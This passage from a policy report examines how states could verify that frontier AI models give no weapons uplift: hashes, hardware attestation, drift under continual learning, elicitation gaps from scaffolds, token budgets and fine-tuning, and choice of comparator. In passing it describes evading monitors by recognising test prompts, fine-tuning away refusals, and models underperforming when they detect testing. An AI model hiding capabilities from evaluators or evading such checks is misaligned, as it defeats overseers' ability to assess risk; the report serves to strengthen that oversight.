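| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Ordinary | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Frequent checks need a strict alarm threshold. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. To avoid this, the team tracking log probabilities reported a change only when the signal was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

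None of these methods shows whether a change is dangerous. They can flag a switch to a new type of chip, yet may miss a change that affects only weapons-related requests. For example, if a company loosens its biology classifier, the model's response to the letter "x" stays the same. An inspector could send biology questions instead, but those might trigger the account-based checks that OpenAI describes, and the inspector would then no longer see what a new user sees.

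A company that wanted to hide a change could also learn to recognise the monitoring prompts and serve stored answers to them. *API-TAIL* (2026) makes this harder by using natural prompts and collecting one response to each. It counts how many responses the claimed model would be very unlikely to produce, after allowing for legitimate differences in hardware and settings. The auditor has to run the claimed model to calculate those probabilities, so the developer of a closed model would have to cooperate.

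### Hashes and attestation

With the developer's cooperation, an inspector can check the model file. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one weight gives a different one. The testers record the hash along with the finding, and an inspector can later recompute it and compare the two. The comparison has no sampling error, and other states can see the hash without seeing the weights.

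A matching hash proves that the company still has the tested file, but not that it uses that file to answer customers. The record needs separate hashes for the system instructions, the classifiers and the routing rules, since any of those can change while the weights stay the same. A hash also doesn't measure the size of a change, because converting the weights to another file format alters the hash as completely as months of retraining would. For an open-weight model, anyone can check the hash of the published file, but that hash doesn't cover copies that users have modified.

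Hardware attestation connects the hash to the machine running the model. The chipmaker builds a secret key into the processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software and weights it loads and signs the hashes with that key. The inspector checks the signature against the chipmaker's public records, then compares the hashes with those in the finding. According to yam News' *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), legal experts and people in the industry want every AI response to carry a signed statement of this kind, giving the model's identifier, weight hash and precision, and a hash of the system instructions. Some services already name the model in their responses, but a court has no way to verify the name.

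Attestation covers only the machines that take part. A company could attest one group of servers and run a different model on another, so inspectors would also need to know where customers' requests go. They would also have to trust the chipmaker, which may be difficult if it is based in a rival country. Mathematical proofs that a particular set of weights produced an answer would remove the need to trust the chipmaker, but one such system took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Faster schemes exist, but they too need the provider to cooperate.

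### Models that keep learning

All of these checks assume that the developer stops training a model before testing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers continual learning, in which a model's weights change as it serves users. The hash in the finding would be out of date after the first update, and after six months people would be using a model that nobody had tested.

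Its example is a programming assistant that learns from users' reactions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request, and since most of them have good reasons, it gradually refuses less. Nobody has attacked the model or decided to change it. Constant retesting would not fully solve the problem, because the model might also learn from the tests. By contrast, a memory feature that saves notes about a user doesn't change the weights, and the company can delete the notes.

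In January 2026 the essay judged that continual learning at scale was still some way off for frontier models. It suggests keeping detailed logs of what a model has learned and setting drift bounds, which would require a new evaluation once the model had moved a set distance from its tested state. These bounds are hard to set because a small or narrow change to the weights can have wide effects. Kaplan cites an experiment in which training a model to write insecure code made it misbehave on unrelated questions. Inspectors would also need to measure drift from the version they tested, not from last week's version. A score that rises by 0.1 points a week would pass almost any weekly check but gain more than five points in a year.

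A government could avoid much of this problem by requiring developers to save up what a model has learned and release it in batches, each as a fixed version that somebody can test. This would sacrifice some of the benefit of immediate learning, but without fixed versions, a finding of no uplift could describe only the model as it was when tested.

### Changes too small to matter

Nobody could run a new human trial after every edit to a system instruction, so an agreement needs a rule for ignoring small changes. The equivalence test used for uplift also works here, with a limit on how far the model may change, though for a capability finding only increases in capability matter.

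Whether a developer passes a comparison test depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the developer asks the old and new versions 100 questions each and both score 50%. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −14 to +14 points. If an inspector has to prove that the model has become more capable, the developer passes, and would pass even more easily with a smaller test. If the developer has to show that any increase is below five points, it fails. To have an 80% chance of passing when nothing has changed, it would need about 1,570 questions per version if each version gets different questions, or fewer if both answer the same ones.

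The developer should therefore have to show that a change is negligible. It knows what it altered and can run both versions side by side, while outsiders may not know there was an update. Strict rules could discourage useful changes, including urgent repairs to model safeguards, so an agreement could let developers make such repairs first and test them afterwards, and could accept automated comparisons for routine updates. Testing this often is feasible. Since the Claude Code problems, for example, Anthropic has committed to running a broad set of evaluations on every change to that product's system instructions.

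The comparison has to cover more than the model's default setting. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. Even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice. When Kaplan switched off step-by-step reasoning, behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share increased. A developer that tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, could honestly report no change, and the drift would appear when somebody turned reasoning off to save money. In a preliminary run, a single score averaged across seven kinds of behaviour also failed to show the changes, because they were concentrated in a few of those kinds.

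The limit should depend on how close the original finding came to the threshold. The invented trial of 400 people left room for only 2 more points of uplift below its 10-point threshold. But automated tests produce scores, and there is no established way to convert those into uplift. Until there is one, a developer whose finding was only just below the threshold has little basis for calling any measurable gain in relevant skills negligible.

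## How much more can an unchanged model do with new tools and better testing?

A matching hash proves that a model's weights haven't changed since the test, but people may still get more out of the model than the testers did. The weights determine only how the model responds to a given input. A user's results also depend on the instructions, the model's tools, the scaffold around it and how long it can keep working, all of which tend to improve after release.

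A technique that makes a finished model more capable is known as a post-training enhancement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put many such techniques on one scale. They asked how much more computing power a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

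The gain is C′/C, where C is the computing power used to train the enhanced model and C′ is what a model without the enhancement would need to match it. For example, Toolformer was a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so the gain was more than 20.

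Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a 20-fold increase would. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. For GPT-4, that would have been under $500,000, on the estimate that Davidson and colleagues used. Many organisations that could never train a frontier model can afford that.

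The survey relied on other researchers' results, and each figure applies only to particular benchmarks. A calculator helps with arithmetic but little else, so a gain equivalent to 20 times the training compute on one benchmark does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute. More recent studies mostly report the change in success rate or cost.

### Scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, gave five current models the same general-assistant tasks, such as browsing the web and reading files, under three scaffolds. One let the model alternate between thinking and acting, one made it write a full plan first, and one split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 14 percentage points depending on the scaffold, or by 28 once Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, while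 GPT-5.5's varied by only 6.

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results did not support this. Some of the difference may come from tools, because the simplest scaffold had a different set from the other two. The models also ran with their reasoning modes off, and a determined user would turn them on.

Replacing one good scaffold with another may achieve very little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared two commercial programming scaffolds with METR's own general-purpose ones by the length of task each model could complete. Claude Code came out ahead for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of METR's resamples, or about half, and Codex came out ahead for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it proceeds, whereas the models in its tests worked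 unsupervised.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much larger effect when the starting point was a basic scaffold. In late 2024, the best scaffolds from outside developers raised the success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40%. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cannot tell whether scaffolds are nearing their limits or the benchmark has become too easy. Historically, the newest model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's model with the best scaffold. A state therefore can't assume that an older model it has cleared is harmless just because newer models score higher in simple tests.

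Scaffolds also change how much it costs to get a result. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of 18 models, each run with several scaffolds. In the strongest cases, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, a saving they compare to two years of ordinary efficiency progress. Other models did worse after a switch. The specialised scaffolds may also be fitted so closely to their benchmarks that they would help less on other tasks.

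### Tools and prompts

AISI spent two weeks improving the tools, instructions and scaffold of one leading model for cyber tasks. Its success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With these changes, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate. AISI made the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that prompting alone, by asking a model to work through a problem step by step, improved results on many benchmarks as much as increasing training compute more than ninefold. Today's reasoning models do this without a special prompt, so an ordinary test already includes that gain. Testers who didn't know the technique would have missed the gain when testing an earlier model.

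### Longer computation

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, set this limit much higher than usual. They also let the models submit any number of answers, and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. The table gives the average gain for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

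| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
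| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the starting token budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench by about 25%. Increasing the budget by a factor of hundreds made almost no difference on HealthBench.

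Models do much better on cyber tasks when they can use more tokens. AISI tested ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost around $10 on average and never more than $60, which almost any attacker could afford.

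Success on these tasks rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. On that pattern:

number of doublings = log₂(50 ÷ 2) ≈ 4.6

gain per doubling = (30 − 5) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 5.4 points

If the threshold were a 20% success rate, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would measure about 17.5% and clear the model. The same model would reach the threshold if a user let it run to 14 million tokens.

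A budget limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for this year's. In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the two oldest models levelled off early on FrontierMath, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. Testers who keep the same limit for consistency will therefore underestimate newer models more than older ones.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so strictly speaking it produces a different model. This section includes it because other people can do it while the developer's own model stays the same. Anyone can fine-tune a copy of an open-weight model, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed ones.

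Davidson and colleagues report that further training on a carefully cleaned collection of scientific text improved a model's science benchmark scores about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. On mathematics, the gain was equivalent to more than a 67-fold increase. The further training added about 10% to the original training cost. These results are for models from 2023 or earlier and may not carry over to the models of 2026. Independent testers are poorly placed to update the figures, since AISI often has no access to the fine-tuning services for the models it examines.

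Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. AISI describes this as cheap and quick for open-weight models. Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends that developers keep versions for testing that refuse less and possibly have extra training in the capability of concern. If the testers used only the standard version of an open-weight model, their finding does not cover the modified versions people can easily make.

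### Estimating the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test shows a model can do and what a determined user later gets the same model to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim that does not describe the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". Evaluators cannot measure the whole gap on the day of the test, because some of the tools that will widen it do not exist yet, but they can estimate the part that depends on present methods.

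The most direct way to measure this is to test the same model with little effort to elicit its abilities and then with a lot. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. A tester who made only the smaller effort would have missed nearly half of what the model could do on those problems.

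Testers can easily exaggerate the gain from a scaffold by adjusting it until it does well on certain tasks and then reporting its score on those same tasks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a fixed baseline, a pilot study and precautions against this kind of leakage. AISI's researchers also report which techniques failed, so later testers know what has already been tested fairly.

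Evaluators can also check whether a model was still improving when it reached the limit. McFadyen and colleagues calculate the slope at that point:

slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀(2)

If a model scores 28% with 25 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, the slope is 2 ÷ log₁₀(2), or about 6.6 points for every tenfold increase in budget. A slope below 1 point is treated as levelling off. A steep slope shows that the test stopped too soon, but a flat slope is weaker evidence that the model has reached its limit, because a poor scaffold or a strict time limit can also stop a model from using a larger budget.

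When a new model is only a small advance on the last one, developers can sometimes estimate the gap from the gains in earlier assessments. The Frontier Model Forum advises more extensive experiments after a larger advance.

OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. A no-uplift finding is a claim about the most a model can do, so a one-time test cannot support it unless the testers add an allowance for what they may have missed.

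Davidson and colleagues proposed allowing for later improvements with a "safety buffer" in 2023, so that protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the one thought to be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques, limiting how long the result stays valid, or both. OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold.

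The right allowance is hard to determine because the gains above range from close to zero to close to 30 percentage points, and none comes from a trial of weapons uplift. The evidence does justify a larger allowance for cyber tasks, where success was still rising at the highest budgets, than for question-and-answer tests on which models level off early.

A model may also perform below its ability in a test, sometimes because it recognises that it is being tested. Testers need to rule this out before they take a low score as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

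### Users who are still learning

The result of a human trial depends on how well the participants use the model as well as on what the model can do. In the Active Site trial, which found no significant gain in completing the core laboratory tasks, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. They could have photographed their experiments and asked what was going wrong, and their four hours of training had covered how to use images. Some participants hardly used the models, while the heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks.

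*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* gives only limited support for the idea that better-trained novices would have succeeded. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, neither the number of images people uploaded nor how heavily they used the models predicted who would succeed. AISI, however, reports that novices in its own laboratory studies were more likely to succeed if they interacted with the model more. Neither result shows whether better training would have helped, because participants chose how much to use the models. Some may have asked more questions because they were engaged, and others because they were stuck.

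Practice may also help beginners less than one might expect, because they may not know enough to recognise the bad advice the models often gave or to ask the right follow-up question.

Even so, according to the paper, novices will probably get better at using models as they become more familiar with them and as the products improve. It cautions against treating its result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models with additional scaffolds and tools. The co-author who wrote for METR adds that outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a new model. Participants in the trial also could not study the tasks outside their daily four-hour sessions, a limit a real attacker would not face.

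### Do ideal conditions exaggerate the danger?

Elicitation can also overstate how much a model would help a novice. Professional testers have engineers, large budgets and tasks with clear goals, and a lone novice has none of these. AISI cautions that results from controlled tests may not carry over to real settings, where there are delays, costs and difficulties in combining different systems. In the Active Site trial, models that did very well on biology benchmarks gave novices much less help in a laboratory than their scores suggested. Even this trial was easier than a real project, because the laboratory was fully equipped, the organisers had simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project.

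Feedback is a good example of ideal support, because someone with a hard scientific question usually has nobody to check the model's answers. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model try again raised its score by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it.

This objection is stronger for biology than for hacking. An attacker who tries to break into a computer often finds out at once whether the attempt worked, so the feedback in a cyber test is fairly realistic. Laboratory work may take days to give a result, and a failed experiment does not always show what went wrong.

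Once somebody publishes a scaffold that took a team of engineers two weeks to build, a user can download it in minutes. Support that counts as ideal on the day of the test may be ordinary a year later, and a no-uplift finding has to hold for that whole period.

It makes sense to match the test to the actor. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider how much effort the expected adversaries would make and which techniques they could obtain. It also separates faults that anyone could fix, such as a bad prompt, from obstacles that only some adversaries could overcome and from real limits of the model. Testers can report results at several levels of effort, as McFadyen and colleagues recommend for computing budgets. Results at small budgets indicate what a poorly funded actor could do, and those at large budgets indicate what a state could do.

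### What testers should record

A later reader can't tell from a score alone whether a new technique adds something or the original test already allowed for it. AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and notes that only some organisations do so. Reports need similar detail on the other sources of improvement.

| Source of later gains | What the record should include |
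|---|---|
| Scaffold | The exact version, the alternatives tried and the score with each |
| Tools | Every tool the model could use, and any that did not work properly |
| Computation | All limits, the number of attempts, scores at several budgets and the slope at the highest one |
| Fine-tuning | Whether testers trained the model further, for what purpose and how much, and whether they removed its refusals |
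| Prompting | The prompts, the hours spent improving them and the testers' experience |
| Feedback | Whether anyone told the model or the participants that an answer was right |
| Users | Their training, their hours of practice and the features they actually used |

The record should also separate what the testers checked from what the developer told them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on OpenAI's statements about elicitation and the tools available to the model. If one of those statements turns out to be wrong, readers need to know which conclusions depended on it.

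A scaffold released a year after the test might let the model do the same work with one-eighth of the tokens. If the original testers stopped at 50 million tokens and the score had been flat since 5 million, this efficiency alone is unlikely to change the result, although the scaffold might still help the model in other ways. If the score was still rising at 50 million, using 50 million tokens with the new scaffold would be equivalent to using about 400 million in the original test, which the finding does not cover.

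## Should a model be compared with the world before AI or with its current rivals?

Uplift is the chance of success with the model minus the chance of success with the comparator. New scaffolds and longer computation raise the first number, but the second rises too, because the tools people can get without the model keep improving. Suppose a novice had a 4% chance of completing a harmful task with the tools of 2021, has a 12% chance with the best chatbot now on sale, and would have a 14% chance with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2 percentage points compared with the current chatbot and 10 compared with the tools of 2021.

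Testers find a difference of 2 points when they use a moving comparator, which is whatever is available at the time of the test, and 10 points when they use a fixed comparator, frozen at a named date. If the limit is 5 points, the model passes against today's chatbot but fails against the tools of 2021, and its government could truthfully announce either result. Policy writers call the 2 points the model's marginal risk. Its absolute risk is the total danger it poses, regardless of what its rivals offer.

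### The case for each

Marginal risk is the natural measure for deciding whether to release a particular model. Withholding the model leaves users with the older chatbot, not with the tools they had in 2021, so the decision affects only the last 2 points.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known academic case for marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted analysts to describe a threat, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open-weight models make matters worse than closed models or older technology such as web search. They concluded that the research then available was not good enough to establish that extra risk. Their point is hard to dispute, because a study showing that a chatbot can recite facts about a pathogen is weak evidence of danger if nobody checks whether a library could supply the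 same facts.

The idea soon reached American policy. TechFreedom (2024), a think tank, quotes a Commerce Department agency's report that compared open-weight models with closed models and with "other technologies more generally". But the principle that a model should be compared with something does not settle whether testers should keep updating the baseline. A comparison with a search engine from 2021 would answer Kapoor and colleagues' complaint about missing comparisons as well as a comparison with current tools would.

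For a state's promise, the fixed comparator, the world before AI, fits better. A government that undertakes not to let AI help people build weapons has made a promise about AI as a whole, and the people at risk face the full 14% however much each release contributed to it. The finding is also more stable. If the 12% chatbot were withdrawn and the next best gave a novice only 7%, the new model's marginal uplift would rise from 2 points to 7 even though the model itself had not changed.

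The fixed comparator also becomes less useful once AI in general has passed the limit, because every strong model then fails and the test no longer distinguishes slightly more dangerous models from much more dangerous ones. Biology may be close to that point, since OpenAI already treats its whole GPT-5.6 family as High capability in that field. A state would then have to rely on safeguard findings for its leading models, but it could still compare new models with their current rivals to decide which need the most attention.

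### How small gains add up

Suppose the limit is 5 points and every release adds 3 points over the best rival.

| Release | Chance of success | Gain over the best rival | Gain over tools without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | – |
| First | 7% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 10% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 13% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Tenth | 34% | 3 points | 30 points |

After *n* releases, the gain over the fixed comparator is 3*n* points, so it exceeds 5 points at the second release. The gain over the best rival is 3 points every time, so no release fails the moving test, even though a novice's chance of success has risen more than eightfold by the tenth release.

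A developer could also pass by splitting a large improvement across several releases. A single release that added 9 points over the best rival would fail, but three releases that added 3 points each would pass, even though the public would end up in the same position. Developers now release models every few weeks, so this could happen unintentionally.

Using ratios instead of differences doesn't solve the problem. If three successive releases each double the success rate, the rate rises eightfold, but the ratio between each release and the one before is only 2, well below Vaccaro and colleagues' example threshold of 5.

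The moving test is also much harder to run well, because it has to measure small differences. To have an 80% chance of showing that a true gain of 3 percentage points is below 5, with the usual 95% interval, testers need about 2,000 people per group for the first release (7% against 4%). They need about 8,600 for the tenth (34% against 31%), because results vary more as success rates get closer to one half. With the fixed comparator, roughly 35 people per group would usually be enough to show that the tenth release is over the limit. No published uplift trial has come close to 2,000 people per group, so a moving test with a 5-point limit would usually be inconclusive.

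### The comparators that developers and NIST use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (the version that took effect in July 2026) both use fixed comparators for some of their weapons thresholds, but the comparators have different dates. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office of the US standards agency NIST, takes the opposite approach in its draft guide *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which covers only the additional or novel risk that a model introduces.

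| Rule | Comparator |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, help for novices with known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, large-scale hacking | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| Anthropic, help for well-funded teams with novel weapons | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic, help for people with basic training with known weapons | None stated |
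| U.S. AI Safety Institute, all misuse | Tools that threat actors already have, including existing models |

Using 2023 instead of 2021 as the baseline exempts whatever GPT-4 and its contemporaries added. In biology they may have added little, though the early trials were too small to settle this. Rules without a date leave more room for argument. If a rival's model has already automated attacks on well-defended computers, a developer could claim that the bottleneck no longer exists and that its own model did not remove it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses both approaches in one table. Its middle tier for weapons keeps the 2021 date, while the tier below covers models with minimal advantage over public information or search engines, which improve every year.

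TechFreedom criticised NIST's first draft in 2024 for leaving out marginal risk, and NIST listed a "marginal risk" framework among the points it had emphasised in the second. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, asked developers to release test environments for AI agents so that independent researchers could assess a model's marginal risk by comparing it with others, including weaker and open ones. The second draft says developers should prioritise testing for a misuse risk if a less capable model already presents it, but should also include existing models in the baseline when estimating that risk, which makes the new model's contribution look smaller. No final version appears to have followed. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on new draft guidance, announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

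### What developers may do when a rival goes first

A company whose threshold uses a fixed comparator can still take rivals into account later. OpenAI decides whether a model is High in biology by comparison with 2021. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, then judges whether the model's safeguards are sufficient, considering, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold.

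Under a separate clause, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its protections stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

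These conditions are better than none, and the public announcement matters most because it would let outsiders object. But the condition about overall risk is also a marginal test, so it has the accumulation problem. Staying ahead of the rival doesn't prevent a decline in safeguards either. If the rival has almost none, a company could satisfy the clause with slightly more, and every other company with the same clause could follow. The wording may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the Critical level for cybersecurity.

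Anthropic's rules on responding to rivals have loosened over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures. Since February 2026, the company has committed to a lower set of protections whatever other developers do, and has treated the stronger ones as recommendations for the whole industry.

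Under the current policy, Anthropic will also match or exceed its competitors' efforts if it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. It will delay its own models until it can do so. If it has a clear lead, it will delay as needed to make such a case itself. Both commitments apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, so they would not affect a weapons finding about a less capable model.

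Anthropic's procedure for marginal arguments is the most useful part for anyone drafting an agreement. In its regular risk reports, the company must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its protections, and must acknowledge when that risk is significant even if the company adds little to the total. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also describe how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

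Extra approval makes a marginal argument slower and more visible, but the approving bodies belong to the company and see the comparison it has prepared. Williams and Freund point out that a clause of the older kind rewards a company for arguing that its marginal contribution is small even when it isn't. The same incentive exists wherever a low estimate of that contribution allows a release, and it would be stronger for a government whose companies are competing with another country's.

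### If others offer the same help anyway

The usual objection to a fixed comparator is that it restrains one developer without achieving anything. Anthropic uses a version of this objection to explain its 2026 rewrite. It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

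Comparing a model with its current rivals can be correct for an individual company. When an open-weight model with the same abilities is already on thousands of hard drives, blocking a closed model changes little for someone able to run the open one. But the comparison fails when every developer uses it. Suppose two developers each offer a model that gives a novice a 14% chance of success, and without either model the chance would be 4%. Removing one model changes nothing, because the other remains, but removing both lowers the chance by 10 percentage points. Each developer's marginal contribution is zero, although together they account for the whole increase.

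A standard way to divide such a total in economics is the Shapley value, which averages each party's contribution over every order in which the parties could have arrived. Whichever developer comes first adds 10 points and the other adds none, so each gets a share of 5. An agreement need not adopt this formula, but the example shows that a developer can bear some responsibility even if its marginal contribution is zero. If both held back, none of the 10 points would be added. Anthropic writes that society should care about the risk to "the ecosystem as a whole", and a treaty that bound both developers would address that risk. The objection is therefore a better argument for binding more developers than for giving each of them an easier test.

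Two equally capable models may not help an actor equally, because a rival's model is an alternative only to the extent that the actor can get answers from it. If the rival's classifiers reliably block weapons questions, or the company sells the model only to vetted customers, testers should not count its full abilities in the comparator. An open-weight model needs hardware and some skill to run, which a novice may lack. A moving comparator based only on the highest benchmark score on the market would therefore overstate the help people already have and understate the new model's uplift.

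Governments can separate measuring a model's uplift from deciding whether to allow its release. A finding could record that a model gives 10 points of uplift over the tools of 2021, and the government could still allow its release because a downloadable rival gives nearly as much. Everyone would then know that the government had allowed a model over the limit, and why. If the model were compared only with its current rivals, the record would show no uplift and the government would not have to explain the release.

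### Rebuilding the tools of 2021

Researchers cannot easily give a control group the internet as it was in 2021. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, and many of the pages they link to contain AI-written text. Blocking AI tools is not fully reliable either, since four people in the internet group of Active Site's trial used some anyway. YouTube, which participants in that trial found most useful, has also gained several years of laboratory videos made without AI since 2021.

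Testers could try to recreate the web before AI with archived pages and an offline search index, but an archive leaves out much of what people used, including videos, forums and replies from strangers. A control group recruited in 2026 would also differ from one recruited before AI, even without access to a chatbot, because people who have asked chatbots questions for three years may have learned a good deal from them or lost the habit of searching patiently.

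If testers gave one group the old archive and the other today's internet plus the model, they would credit the model with every improvement since 2021, including better videos and cheaper equipment. An intermediate comparator solves this: today's tools with generative AI taken out, as far as testers can manage it. If a novice has a 5% chance with those, the gain in the opening example divides into three parts:

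gain since 2021 = (new model − best rival) + (best rival − today's tools without AI) + (today's tools without AI − tools of 2021)

10 = (14 − 12) + (12 − 5) + (5 − 4) = 2 + 7 + 1

The new model accounts for 2 points, earlier AI for 7 and everything else for 1. A state's promise about AI concerns the 9 points that come from AI, so "today's tools without AI" is probably a better comparator for a treaty than any particular year. It always excludes AI but includes ordinary progress in other tools. It will get harder to apply as AI becomes part of more products, and testers would have to list what they removed.

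Measuring the control group once and reusing the result for every later model would cost less, but a single small group gives an imprecise baseline. For example, the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet group has a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. An error of several percentage points in the baseline would carry over into every finding that used it. Reuse also requires the same tasks and the same kind of recruits, and the tasks are no longer useful if the answers leak.

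Using old AI models as the comparator raises different problems. Testers can use the best models of 2023 only if someone has kept them running, which for closed models depends on the developers. Testers must also decide which tools to give the old model. A 2023 model with a 2026 scaffold can do more than anyone managed with it in 2023, so it would make a new model's uplift look smaller. To keep the comparator fixed, testers must run the old model with the old scaffold and the old limits on computation.

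### Several models at once

An actor who can reach one model can usually reach several, and they may be good at different things. Suppose a task has two independent stages, and a novice without AI has a 20% chance of completing each. The chance of completing both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. One model doubles the chance at the first stage only, and a second model does so at the second stage only.

| Tools | First stage | Second stage | Whole task | Gain |
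|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 20% | 4% | – |
| First model | 40% | 20% | 8% | 4 points |
| Second model | 20% | 40% | 8% | 4 points |
| Both models | 40% | 40% | 16% | 12 points |

Each model stays within a 5-point limit when compared with tools without AI, but together they exceed it by a wide margin. Testers who use only a fixed comparator will therefore miss the problem if they examine one model at a time. They can also miss it with a moving comparator. If they give one group the first model and another group the second, both groups succeed 8% of the time and the measured uplift is zero.

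The remedy is to give the model group everything the comparison group has, plus the new model. If the comparison group has the first model and the model group has both, the difference is 8 points and the second model fails. Such tests are more realistic, and CITP recommended something similar when it asked developers to assess how their models might serve as components in larger systems. But the number of possible combinations soon becomes unmanageable, since ten models already make 45 pairs. Testers would have to let participants choose freely from a set of leading models, as Active Site did, and accept that the result describes the set rather than any one model. That result may be more relevant to a promise that covers all the AI in a country.

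### Setting the comparator in a treaty

If each government chose its own comparator, each would have reason to choose a generous one. The choice of date alone would favour some countries. A comparator fixed at 2023 would exempt what the leading American models could already do by then, and a later date would exempt more. A moving comparator favours countries that are behind, since their models will seldom exceed the best one available. If the comparator were fixed before AI, a country that is catching up would reach the limit after the leaders' models already offered the same help, and it would probably call that unfair.

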